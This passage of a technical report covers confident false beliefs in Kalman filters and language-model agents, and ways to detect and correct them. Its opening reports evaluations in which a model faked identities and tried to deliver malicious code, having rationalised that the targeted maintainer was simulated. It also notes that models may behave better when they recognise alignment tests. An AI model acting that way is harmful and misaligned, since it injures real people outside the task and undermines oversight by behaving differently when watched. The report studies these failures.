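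As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its acknowledgement of harm had similarly declined during Anthropic's incident. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this increase. Another model reviewed the tool responses from the 25 runs and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, supported a link in one, and did neither in six. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task, but describe their evidence about its cause as fairly indirect.

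### Whether newer models are better

Both organizations then built simulated exercises to compare models. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package. UK AISI's figures include only attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Anthropic's test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
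| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The problem also affects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted delivery in 32% of UK AISI's runs. In Anthropic's test, every model that took a severely harmful action had written that something about the situation was fake, which was correct because the test was simulated. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and took fewer severe actions when they reached it.

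Anthropic thinks better training explains the improvement. Its main evidence is a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 that branched off from the same point in training. One received more exercises designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released version about 4.1. Anthropic left early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

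The newer models also recognize alignment tests more often, and may behave better because of it. In UK AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, and later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organizations. The comparison of the two versions of Mythos 5 is the most direct evidence that training helped, but the scores also come from simulated tests, and the version that got the extra exercises might have become better at recognizing them as tests.

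METR, an independent evaluator, may be able to say more. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to Anthropic staff and to records from well beyond the incidents, initially for eight weeks. UK AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on these incidents yet.

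## How can a confident false belief be detected?

A system's own confidence can't reveal that the system is wrong. After the level jumped by 10, the averaging filter calculated a standard deviation of 0.07 when its estimate was off by 5, and it would have calculated the same figure if the level had never moved. Detecting the error requires information that the estimate doesn't already determine. For a filter, the most convenient source is the next reading, because the filter has already computed a prediction of that reading and a variance for the prediction's error.

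### The size of the innovations

The standard test uses the same score as a validation gate, the normalised innovation squared (NIS), $\epsilon$, which is the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance. If the model is right, the NIS averages $m$ when a sensor measures $m$ numbers together, or 1 per measured number. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that an average above 1 per measured number means the filter is overconfident or biased, and an average below 1 means it is too cautious.

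Single values vary a lot. With one measurement per step, one in twenty exceeds 3.8 even when the filter is working correctly, so engineers average them over a window. According to *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020), the sum over $K$ steps follows a chi-squared distribution with $Km$ degrees of freedom. For $m = 1$ and $K = 50$, the average should therefore lie between about 0.65 and 1.43 95% of the time.

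The averaging filter fails this test immediately. Its first reading after the jump scores about 99, which raises a 50-step average by nearly 2. According to Gustafsson and Hendeby, an engineer has to redesign the filter if its model of the motion or the sensor is wrong, but only has to restart it after faulty readings or numerical trouble.

### Slow drift

A small, steady error is harder to find. Suppose the level drifts upward by 0.05 per step and the filter assumes process noise of $Q = 0.01$. The filter's estimate settles about 0.48 too low, while its reported standard deviation is 0.31. The NIS then averages 1.25, inside the 95% band.

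The signs of the innovations are more informative here. *Goodness of Fit Tests for Sequential Orbit Determination* sets out criteria from Bar-Shalom and others, which require innovations to average zero, be uncorrelated over time, and have the right size. In the example they average 0.53 over 50 steps, which is 3.5 standard errors above zero.

The correlation test checks whether one innovation helps to predict the next. If readings above the prediction tend to follow one another, the filter has failed to use information it already had. In a healthy filter, the correlation between successive innovations over 50 steps should stay within about 0.28 of zero in 95% of cases. The drift produces a correlation of about 0.2, so the test would usually need a longer window to detect it. The test can also detect errors that swing back and forth and average zero.

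A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small excesses instead of averaging them. In the version described in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), the alarm goes off when the running total $a_n$ reaches a threshold:

$$a_n = \max(a_{n-1} + \epsilon_n - \gamma,\; 0)$$

The constant $\gamma$ has to be larger than the average of $\epsilon$ in a healthy filter, so that the total keeps falling back to zero. With $\gamma = 1.1$, the drift raises the total by about 0.15 per step. A threshold of 50 would catch the drift in roughly 300 steps, with a false alarm about once in 10,000 steps. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but give more false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to choose the threshold for a desired false-alarm rate. It also analyses how much damage an attacker can do by altering sensor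 readings without triggering the alarm. MITRE's patent *Systems and Methods for fault detection in Kalman filter estimation* (2025) describes running several such monitors over different lengths of time, each with its own threshold.

### Comparing estimates with the truth

In a simulation, the engineer knows the true state and can test the estimate directly. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) divides the squared error of the estimate by its claimed variance, and its average should equal the number of quantities estimated. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that this test is possible only in simulation or with a separate system that supplies the true state. One run is not enough, so the NEES is averaged over several. For a three-dimensional position averaged over ten runs, *Recursive Distributed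 Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) gives a 95% band of 1.68 to 4.7 around the expected value of 3.

The NEES can reveal errors that are hard to see in the innovations, because an innovation also contains the sensor's noise. With an assumed sensor variance of 1, the averaging filter calculates a variance of 0.01 for its estimate after 100 readings. If the estimate's real variance were 0.06, the NIS would average only 1.05. The innovation test is therefore weakest when the filter is most confident. A simulation can also miss errors, because it contains only the faults its designer thought of.

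### Testing only the accepted readings

Many trackers calculate the NIS after the validation gate has removed the most surprising readings, which lowers the average. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) works out the effect for a tracker whose model is exactly right. When each reading consists of two numbers and the gate admits 95% of correct readings, the average NIS falls from 2 to 1.685. If the tracker also picks the nearest of several candidates, the average falls further, to 0.91 with two candidates and 0.38 with five.

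Some filters adjust their assumed sensor noise until the NIS has its textbook average. Gating lowers this average, so such a filter reduces its assumed noise to compensate. In Or's simulations, the assumed noise variance fell to about 80% of the true value. That narrowed the gate, and the share of accepted readings fell from 93.6% to 91.0%. When the average was compared with the correct value for gated readings instead, the assumed variance was 104% of the true value. Even then the NEES averaged 4.4 instead of 4, so a tracker can pass the corrected innovation test and still be overconfident.

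Or's tracker was following the right object, but the average NIS may not reveal when a tracker has locked on to the wrong one, like the captured filter that was 12 away from its target with a claimed standard deviation of 0.31. With a gate threshold of 9, accepted readings from the right object would have an average NIS of about 0.97, and so would those from a second object that stays still and has the same noise. A tracker that rejects every reading produces no new NIS values, so a display of the average would keep showing the last healthy figure.

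A tracker can detect a confident false belief by also monitoring the readings it rejects. If its sensor picks up only the target, two rejections in a row should be extremely rare. In clutter, rejections are normal, so the tracker has to check whether the rejected readings cluster in one place.

### Conflict between prior and data

Statisticians developed the same kind of test for models unrelated to tracking. In 1980, George Box proposed checking a Bayesian model against its prior predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible set of data before any are observed. If the real data are among the least probable, something in the model is probably wrong. *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* (Piché, 2014) proves that the innovation test is equivalent to a check of this type.

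In the thermometer example, the expected temperature is 20 and the predicted variance of the reading is 5. A reading of 26 scores 7.2, which should happen less than 1% of the time, and a reading of 60 scores 320. This check clearly distinguishes the two readings, although the ordinary update gave both the same estimated variance.

A low probability can result from a faulty prior or a faulty thermometer. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed checking these separately. They first test whether the data fit the assumed measurement process. If so, they test the prior, using only the summary of the data that is informative about the unknown quantity. Suppose four readings are 24, 25, 27 and 28. They scatter about as much as expected from a thermometer with error variance 4, so the first check passes. Their average of 26 has a variance of 1, which makes the predicted variance 2 and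 the score 18. A score at least this high should occur about once in 45,000 cases, so the expectation of 20 is the most likely source of the mismatch.

The four readings could still share a bias, in which case the prior was right. The check also has little power against a vague prior. Someone who expects 20 degrees with a variance of 1,000 will see no conflict with a reading of 60.

### Predictable changes of mind

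A language model rarely states a prediction with a variance, so researchers usually cannot calculate its NIS. They have used substitutes, such as the yes-or-no belief probe in household games and the rereading of Mythos 5's evidence out of context. Another approach is to look for a pattern in how beliefs change, without considering the evidence.

It relies on a property of Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be a claim and $E$ the evidence that may arrive. Averaged over everything $E$ could turn out to be, the posterior equals the prior:

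$$\sum_E P(E)\,P(H \mid E) = \sum_E P(H, E) = P(H)$$

Suppose a reasoner is 70% sure of a claim and consults a source that is right 80% of the time. The source will support the claim with probability 0.62, which raises the belief to 90%, or contradict it with probability 0.38, which lowers the belief to 37%. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is still 70%. A rational reasoner can expect their belief to change, but can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because then they should already have adjusted it. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It is closely related to the requirement that innovations average zero and be uncorrelated.

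He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They recorded a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, and fitted a straight line to the change:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. A slope of 0.1 means two beliefs 40 percentage points apart move another 4 points apart on average. Models with a positive slope tend to become more confident in whatever they already leaned toward, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

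The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in three domains. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The prompt either gave no special instructions, asked for critical thinking, or ordered the model to argue only for its existing belief.

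Step-by-step reasoning gave a positive score in 51 of 54 combinations. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Asking for critical thinking made almost no difference overall (0.072, against 0.075 without instructions). Debate reduced entrenchment, and none of the 18 forecasting scores under debate differed significantly from zero.

### How far to trust the Martingale Score

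A positive slope could come from an underconfident first answer rather than from stubbornness. Suppose a model first gives 60% when its knowledge supports 70%, and 40% when its knowledge supports 30%. If reasoning then corrects both answers, the slope is 1, even though the final beliefs are correct.

He et al.'s main evidence that timid first answers don't fully explain the scores is that combinations of model and instructions with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score near zero went with slightly better accuracy than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 went with slightly worse. If timid first answers were the whole explanation, larger corrections should have gone with better forecasts. But this is a correlation, and some of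 the instructions told the model to argue for one side. The researchers also say they did not establish the link for paper decisions. Across their data, reasoning moved beliefs slightly toward the truth on average, so timid first answers may still explain part of the effect.

The belief probabilities come from another model, GPT-4o, which read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability for every step. GPT-4o was instructed to answer as an independent observer, so the numbers may partly measure how persuasive the text was to it. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, on about 20 questions each. Purely random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive slopes, because an error that makes the starting belief too high also makes the following change too low, which pushes the slope below zero.

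For paper decisions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored significantly below zero (−0.086 and −0.149) when told to argue only for the existing belief. This is hard to reconcile with the score's intended meaning, because entrenchment should have been strongest under that instruction.

The most serious gap for the failures in this report is that a model would score exactly zero if it never changed its beliefs, or if it raised every belief by the same amount whatever the evidence. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model responds to evidence. The experiments also mostly tested what models do with their own reasoning, and He and colleagues leave the response to newly found evidence for later work. The models they tested are from 2024 and early 2025.

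### Beliefs that a model holds but doesn't state

One can detect a frozen belief by comparing each change in the belief with the change that the evidence justified. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) did this in games with hidden information, where the correct change is known. If an opponent of type 1 plays an action with probability 0.8 and an opponent of type 2 plays it with probability 0.4, seeing that action should double the odds that the opponent is type 1.

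Researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. They measured beliefs by asking the model and by training a linear probe to read the hidden fact from its internal activity just before it acted. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder readout.

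The probe had an advantage over the model because it was trained on thousands of games with known answers, while the model had to answer without any such training. Sobotka and colleagues therefore trained an equally simple predictor on the visible game record alone. It performed nearly as well as the probe only on the opponent's mix of actions. It stayed near chance on quantities that take more calculation, so the models had done some of that calculation themselves.

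In the repeated games, Llama's internal belief changed by about the right amount early on but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen below half its initial value, and in the other two games this took only three turns. This pattern resembles a filter whose gain has fallen too far. Comparing actual with correct changes doesn't require knowing whether the belief is true. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a small effect in the same direction. Across 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated in two-player poker, its estimates were closer to the odds based on the cards alone than to the odds that also used the opponent's actions.

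The models also made poor use of the beliefs they held. In about 95% of the repeated games, choosing the best action for the belief that the probe found would have scored higher than the model's own play. One cause was that the models favored whichever action was labeled "A". They had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably made this worse. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions mostly closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

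### Misreading the world or mishandling it

An agent may do badly because it holds a false belief or because it responds poorly to a true one. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes a test designed to separate the two. An agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and supplier health, change on their own and produce noisy signs. Each week the agent places an order and must write down its reasons. Another model, GPT-5 mini, reads these reasons and lists the conditions the agent identified as problems.

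The costs are compared with two reference policies. One reorders up to a fixed level and ignores all the signs. The other runs an exact Bayes filter for each hidden condition on the same observations as the agent, then picks the cheapest of several actions over about 200 sampled futures. The skill score places the agent between them:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{fixed}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{fixed}} - C_{\text{Bayes}}}$$

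In one run, the fixed rule cost \$9,101, the Bayesian policy cost \$6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 cost \$8,539, which gave Claude a score of 0.26. The table gives results over 50 scenarios. A stockout is a week in which demand exceeded the available stock.

| Model | Problems named | Skill | Stockouts, problem named | Stockouts, problem missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
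| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models named most problems, usually in the week the problem began, yet two of them did worse overall than a rule that ignores every sign of a problem. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting. Stockouts were more common when the agent had named the problem, but the researchers attribute this to severity, because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice.

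Some runs support this conclusion directly. Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port but stopped ordering because it had 104 units in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognized a two-week canal closure but bought so much protection that it was still paying after the canal reopened.

Naming a problem is a low standard for a correct belief. The measures don't count problems that an agent names in calm weeks, so an agent that named all six problems every week would get a perfect detection rate. The two weakest models were also the quickest to name problems, and false alarms could explain some of their overspending. The Bayesian policy is given the true probability that each problem will start or end, while the agents get only a description in words. An agent can correctly identify port congestion but be badly wrong about how long it will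 last, and the test counts this false belief as a failure to act.

### What each method needs

When the truth is unknown, all these methods must rely on observations and the system's responses to them. They will therefore miss a false belief that predicts every observation correctly, such as one based on a sensor with a constant bias.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average NIS | Predictions with variances | Small steady errors; lock-in, if calculated after the gate |
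| Mean and correlation of innovations | A run of readings | Constant sensor bias |
| Cumulative-sum alarm | A threshold and time to accumulate | Errors that stay below the threshold |
| NEES | The true state | Faults that the simulation leaves out |
| Prior-data conflict check | A prior fixed before the data | Vague priors; which source is wrong |
| Martingale Score | Beliefs before and after, on many questions | Beliefs that never change; any single false belief |
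| Size of each belief change | The correct change for each observation | A wrong starting belief |
| Probe of internal activity | Access to the model and known answers for training | Whether the model uses the belief |
| STOCKTAKE | A simulated world with a computable Bayesian policy | False alarms; wrong beliefs about duration |

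## What makes a system give up a false belief, and what does that cost?

A filter that has become too certain gives new readings too little weight to correct a false estimate. Most remedies raise the filter's variance, which raises the gain, but the filter then also gives more weight to readings that are wrong. Remedies for language-model agents have a similar drawback, because an agent that drops beliefs more readily will also drop some true ones.

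### Adding uncertainty to a filter

The simplest remedy is to assume more process noise. In the running example, this let the filter recover from a jump much sooner but made it less accurate while the level stayed constant.

*On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2018) shows that even a little process noise makes the influence of a filter's bad starting estimate die away exponentially. Without process noise, the filter averages its starting estimate with the readings. If the estimate and each reading have the same variance, the estimate still has a weight of about 1% after 100 readings, compared with less than 0.01% when the process noise is $Q = 0.01$.

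Extra noise does less harm when the sensors can remove more of the uncertainty it adds. *Novel Process Noise Model for GNSS Kalman Filter Based on Sensitivity Analysis* (Takayama, Urakubo and Tamaki, 2021) studies this for satellite positioning. Between tall buildings, a receiver should ignore signals that have bounced off walls, but the remaining satellites may all lie along one line across the sky. Their signals then determine the receiver's position well along that line and poorly across it.

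The simulated receiver was stationary, with one satellite overhead and four low in the sky, two to the northeast and two to the southwest. The filter ran with the correct process noise, a variance of 0.01 square metres per step, and again with an extra 1 square metre. The table gives the standard deviation of the position error.

| Direction | Correct noise | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast, well observed | 0.31 m | 0.80 m |
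| Southeast, poorly observed | 1.08 m | 3.38 m |

The filter's model was otherwise right, so there was no divergence to prevent, and the simulation shows only the error that the extra noise caused. The noise added the same uncertainty in both directions at each step, but the satellite measurements removed much less of it to the southeast. Takayama and colleagues propose adding less noise in directions that the satellites observe poorly. This reduced the southeast error to 2.71 metres and left the northeast error at 0.80 metres. On ten minutes of real data from a street with tall buildings, their method reduced the overall error from 4.90 to 4.44 metres. They report no run on those data without extra noise, so the test doesn't show whether the receiver needed any.

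Weather forecasters use covariance inflation for the same purpose. They move each forecast in an ensemble a little further from the average, which widens the spread without changing the average. Moving them 5% further raises the variance by about 10%. Where observations are plentiful, the next update removes most of the added variance. Over an ocean with no observations, 20 rounds would multiply the variance by seven if nothing else changed it. Forecasters can avoid this by inflating less where there are fewer observations.

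### Forgetting old readings

A filter can also reduce the weight of old readings directly, which engineers call fading memory. In the prediction step, it divides the variance by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ slightly below 1:

$$P_{\text{pred}} = \frac{a^2 P}{\lambda} + Q$$

For a constant level with $Q = 0$, a reading that is $j$ steps old has $\lambda^j$ times the weight of the newest one. These weights sum to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is the effective memory length. The software documentation *Fading Kalman Filter* gives 1.01 as a typical setting for a related factor, $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ multiplies the standard deviation, as is usual, then $\lambda = 1/\alpha^2$, or about 0.98, and the effective memory length is about 50 readings.

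The next table assumes that readings have a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how much accuracy a system loses by forgetting old readings that are still valid.

| $\lambda$ | Effective memory | Readings to close half the gap after a jump | Typical error if the level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 readings | 7 | 0.23 |
| 0.98 | 50 readings | 35 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 100 readings | 69 | 0.07 |
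| 0.999 | 1,000 readings | 693 | 0.02 |

Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms*, show that forgetting is equivalent to adding process noise of $(1/\lambda - 1)P$, which is proportional to the current variance. When readings arrive steadily, forgetting can behave identically to adding a fixed amount of process noise. For example, a $\lambda$ of 0.905 gives the same gain as $Q = 0.01$.

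After 100 steps without a reading, the variance of the filter with $Q = 0.01$ rises from 0.095 to about 1.1, while the forgetting filter's variance rises to about 2,000. Engineers call this growth windup. The forgetting filter will then copy the next reading almost exactly, even if that reading is faulty. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) shows that without informative data the variance grows without limit. It also notes that the variance becomes a less meaningful measure of the real error once safeguards regulate it. Tests that compare innovations with the reported variance then become harder to interpret.

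One safeguard against windup is to forget toward a fixed variance $P_\infty$ instead of toward total ignorance:

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{pred}}} = \frac{\lambda}{P} + \frac{1-\lambda}{P_\infty}$$

With $P_\infty = 1$, the variance in the example would never rise above 1, however long the silence. *Adaptive Real-Time Numerical Differentiation with Variable-Rate Forgetting and Exponential Resetting* (2023) combines exponential resetting with a forgetting factor that changes with the filter's recent errors, so the filter forgets faster when it predicts badly.

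Lai and Bernstein tested a similar variable factor in a simulation of a weight on a spring that repeatedly hits a wall missing from the filter's model. Their filter compares its squared prediction errors over roughly the last 4 readings with those over roughly the last 20. When the recent errors are larger, it can discard up to half of its accumulated information in one step. After each of the four collisions, the filter estimated position and speed more accurately than an ordinary Kalman filter with the same process noise.

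In that simulation, every surprising reading reflected a real change, but a faulty sensor would also have made the filter discard information. In the running example, discarding half the information raises the gain from 0.095 to about 0.17, so a false reading 10 away from the estimate would move it by about 1.7 instead of 0.95.

### Restarts and competing explanations

A restart is the extreme case of forgetting. Suppose the filter that has averaged 100 readings gets one that is 10 away from its estimate and resets its variance to 100. The gain is then 0.99. If the level jumped, the estimate is nearly correct after that one reading. If the reading was faulty, the estimate moves 9.9 in the wrong direction, and it takes nine good readings to bring the error below 1 and 99 to bring it below 0.1. Without the restart, the faulty reading would have moved the estimate by only 0.1.

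Instead of committing to one explanation, an engineer can run several filters in parallel, each with its own model, and average their estimates. After each reading, the weight $\mu_i$ of filter $i$ changes according to Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{L_i\,\mu_i}{\sum_j L_j\,\mu_j}$$

Here $L_i$ is the probability density that filter $i$ had assigned to the reading. Suppose one filter assumes $Q = 0.01$, another assumes a jump has just happened ($Q = 100$), and jumps occur once in 10,000 steps. An innovation of 4 gives the jump filter a weight of 1%, an innovation of 5 gives it 43%, and an innovation of 6 gives it 99%. The combined filter's estimate therefore stays smooth between jumps but still reacts quickly to a jump.

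The system would react to a faulty reading as quickly as to a real jump, unless the engineer adds a third model for faults. Suppose one reading in 100 is faulty and a jump occurs at one reading in 10,000. Counting only how often each event happens, a single surprising reading is then 100 times as likely to be a fault as a jump. If the next reading agrees with it, the two explanations are equally likely, because a fault would have had to happen twice. After a third such reading, a jump is 100 times as likely. This assumes that faults are independent, which isn't true of a stuck sensor.

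Running three filters takes about three times the computation of running one. Each filter's weight must also be kept from falling too close to zero. Each uneventful reading divides the odds of the jump filter by about six on average, so after 100 such readings a real jump could no longer restore them. Engineers prevent this by assuming a small chance at every step that the world switches from one model to another. If none of the models is right, the least bad one will still end up with nearly all the weight, as happened with the two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin.

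A robot that locates itself on a map often uses a particle filter, which represents its belief as many guesses about its position. The filter moves the guesses as the robot moves and copies those that best fit the latest observation, so they end up close together. If someone then carries the robot to another room, no guess is near the true position, and none of the copies will be either.

The usual remedy is to scatter some new guesses at random over the map. Suppose the floor covers 1,000 square metres, and a guess is good enough if it is in the right square metre and faces the right one of eight directions. A random guess succeeds one time in 8,000, so with 100 random guesses per step the robot would wait about 80 steps on average. Some systems scatter more guesses when recent observations fit worse than they used to. But a person standing in front of the sensor also worsens the fit, and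 a random guess that lands in a similar-looking corridor may then replace the correct ones.

### Checking, expiry dates and fresh readers

An agent can protect itself against outdated beliefs by looking again before it acts, but this takes more time and computation. In the experiments with changed calendar and mail services, telling agents to look up the stored result and correct any mismatch more than doubled the number of model calls per task. The agent also has to use what it finds. One way to encourage this is Estimate-Verify-Update, which makes an agent write down how an observation compares with what it expected.

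Checking every fact before every action would be wasteful. Suppose acting on an outdated fact wastes 20 times as much time as checking it takes. A check is then worthwhile once the chance that the fact has changed exceeds 1 in 20. A fact with a 2% chance of changing each week is due for a check in the third week, and one with a 0.1% chance after about a year. The drawback is that most checks turn out to be unnecessary, since 94% of those made in the third week would confirm what the agent already believed.

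Another option is to give the evidence to a fresh instance of the model that has not read the history. When Anthropic did this with the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during its attack, the separate instances recognized most of them as signs of a real system. A fresh instance isn't committed to the earlier plan and hasn't read dozens of lines that assume the plan is right. But it also lacks any correct information from the history, so its verdict shouldn't simply replace the first agent's. One could instead ask it how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and combine its answer with the earlier belief using Bayes' rule.

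Starting over with a new instance does not remove expectations from training, because the new instance has the same weights. If the old instance writes a summary for the new one, it may also pass on its false belief as an established fact.

### A Bayesian filter outside the model

A more radical change is to stop relying on the language model to track the agent's beliefs. The Belief-State Engine, described by Chattopadhayay and Halder, is a separate program that updates the agent's belief state by prediction and correction, like the filters above. After each update, the language model only chooses the next action, using the resulting probabilities and a fixed description of the task. It never receives the record of past actions and observations, so the wording of that record can't influence its choice.

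The engine was tested on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one sound, the certainty is 85%, and opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average. After two sounds that agree, the certainty is 97% and opening it gains 6.7 points on average, so it is better to listen again than to open a door after one sound.

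All the agents used gpt-4o, a model from 2024. The agent with the engine opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games, after listening 1.45 times on average. One comparison agent saw only the latest observation, and another kept a description of its belief in words. Both opened a door on their first turn in every game, and each was right 32 times. But when the researchers ran the agent with the engine for another 25 games, it succeeded in 21, or 84%, close to the other agents' 80%. They also did not compare it with an ordinary agent that reasons over its full history, or with a conventional planning program.

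On a larger task, breaking into a simulated network of six machines, the agents' scores didn't clearly differ. The engine averaged −2.8 and the agent with a written belief averaged 7.9, with wide margins of error. The engine also used about a third more text. These results show that a model can act sensibly on probabilities it receives, but they are weak evidence that the engine improves agents in general.

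### When the external filter is wrong

The engine needs a list of every state the world can be in, the effect of each action, and the probability of each observation. For the tiger, this takes only a few numbers. Nobody has such a list for a large codebase or a user's life. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that none of their guarantees hold if the model behind the filter is wrong, and that handling a changing world would require a model of the changes or some form of forgetting. The engine can therefore have all the same problems as the filters above.

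Suppose listening is right only 60% of the time, but the engine is still set to 85%. After two sounds that agree, it reports 97% certainty when the correct figure is 69%. Opening the door then loses 24 points on average. The language model can't detect the error because it receives only the 97% figure.

In one variant of the experiment, the researchers switched off the filter's correction step, so the engine ignored everything the agent heard and kept reporting 50%. The model depended so completely on the filter that the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games. An agent that could read its own history might have noticed the sounds.

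The engine raises a warning if an observation has zero probability under its model, but an inaccurate model may never trigger it. A test like the one used for innovations would do better. Two successive sounds should agree 74.5% of the time if listening is 85% accurate, but only 52% of the time if it is 60% accurate. Counting agreements over many games would reveal the difference without opening a door.

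### Rules that an agent can lose

In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns its world model and keeps testing it. Each belief is a rule with a condition, an action and a predicted result. For example, one rule might predict that an object becomes cool if the agent is holding it and stands at the open fridge. A surprising result can suggest a new rule, but the rule may not guide the agent until separate tests, in different episodes and with different objects, have supported it. A success that the agent achieved by using the rule doesn't count as new support, which guards against a self-confirming loop.

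Counterexamples first narrow a rule to the conditions where it still has support. If too little support remains, the rule stops influencing the agent's actions, but the system keeps its record so that later evidence can restore it. The system retires a rule completely once repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

The most relevant test uses a small grid world with a locked door and three keys. A blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes and a green one for the next 20, and nobody tells the agent about the change. A red key matches the colour of the door but never opens it. The table shows how often agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task, and each figure is based on 60 episodes.

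| Version of the task | Fixed world model, before | Fixed world model, after | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut | 0% | 0% | 62% | 95% |
| Door must be unlocked, then opened | 2% | 0% | 78% | 82% |
| Control without these hidden rules | 48% | 50% | 83% | 78% |

EvoBelief succeeded at least about as often after the change as before. The fixed model's failures in the first two rows don't show belief inertia, since it couldn't do those tasks before the change either. Wang and colleagues used those two versions while developing the system, but EvoBelief still solved 70% of three new sets of episodes, compared with 1% for the fixed model.

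To give up a false belief, an agent has to use some of its steps for experiments, especially at first and again after the change. Without these experiments, the important rules never gained enough support, and the agent did no better than its original expectations allowed.

In these worlds an action generally has the same result every time, so one counterexample is strong evidence against a rule. A correct rule that failed at random 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of producing at least one counterexample in 20 uses. The researchers write that worlds with random failures need statistical tests instead of simple counts, and that experiments with harmful or irreversible effects would need risk limits or human approval.

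### BeliefTrack and its three kinds of failure

Most tests of belief inertia change the agent's environment and check whether the agent notices, so an agent that changed its mind at every opportunity might do well on them. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, a benchmark that also measures belief changes the evidence doesn't justify.

It has two tasks. In Rule Discovery, the model gets a list of possible rules about three numbers, such as "the numbers are in ascending order", and sees examples that do or don't satisfy a hidden rule. In Circuit Diagnosis, it gets a list of possible faults, such as a dead battery or a shorted resistor, and a series of instrument readings. After each piece of evidence, the model must name every rule or fault that is still possible. A program computes the correct set, so the researchers know what the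 model should believe at every turn.

The benchmark reports three failure rates. In a failed stay, new evidence rules nothing out but the model's answer is wrong. In a failed update, a correction replaces an earlier piece of evidence and the model doesn't arrive at the new set of possible hypotheses. In a failed isolation, the model's answer is correct but becomes wrong when a misleading remark is added, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong hypothesis.

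The researchers ran each case three times and counted it as failed if any run failed, which makes the rates look high. If the runs are independent, a 60% rate corresponds to failing about 26% of individual runs. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, the better of the two models they trained.

| Version | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
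|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| With instructions | 49% | 69% | 81% | 47% | 64% | 81% |
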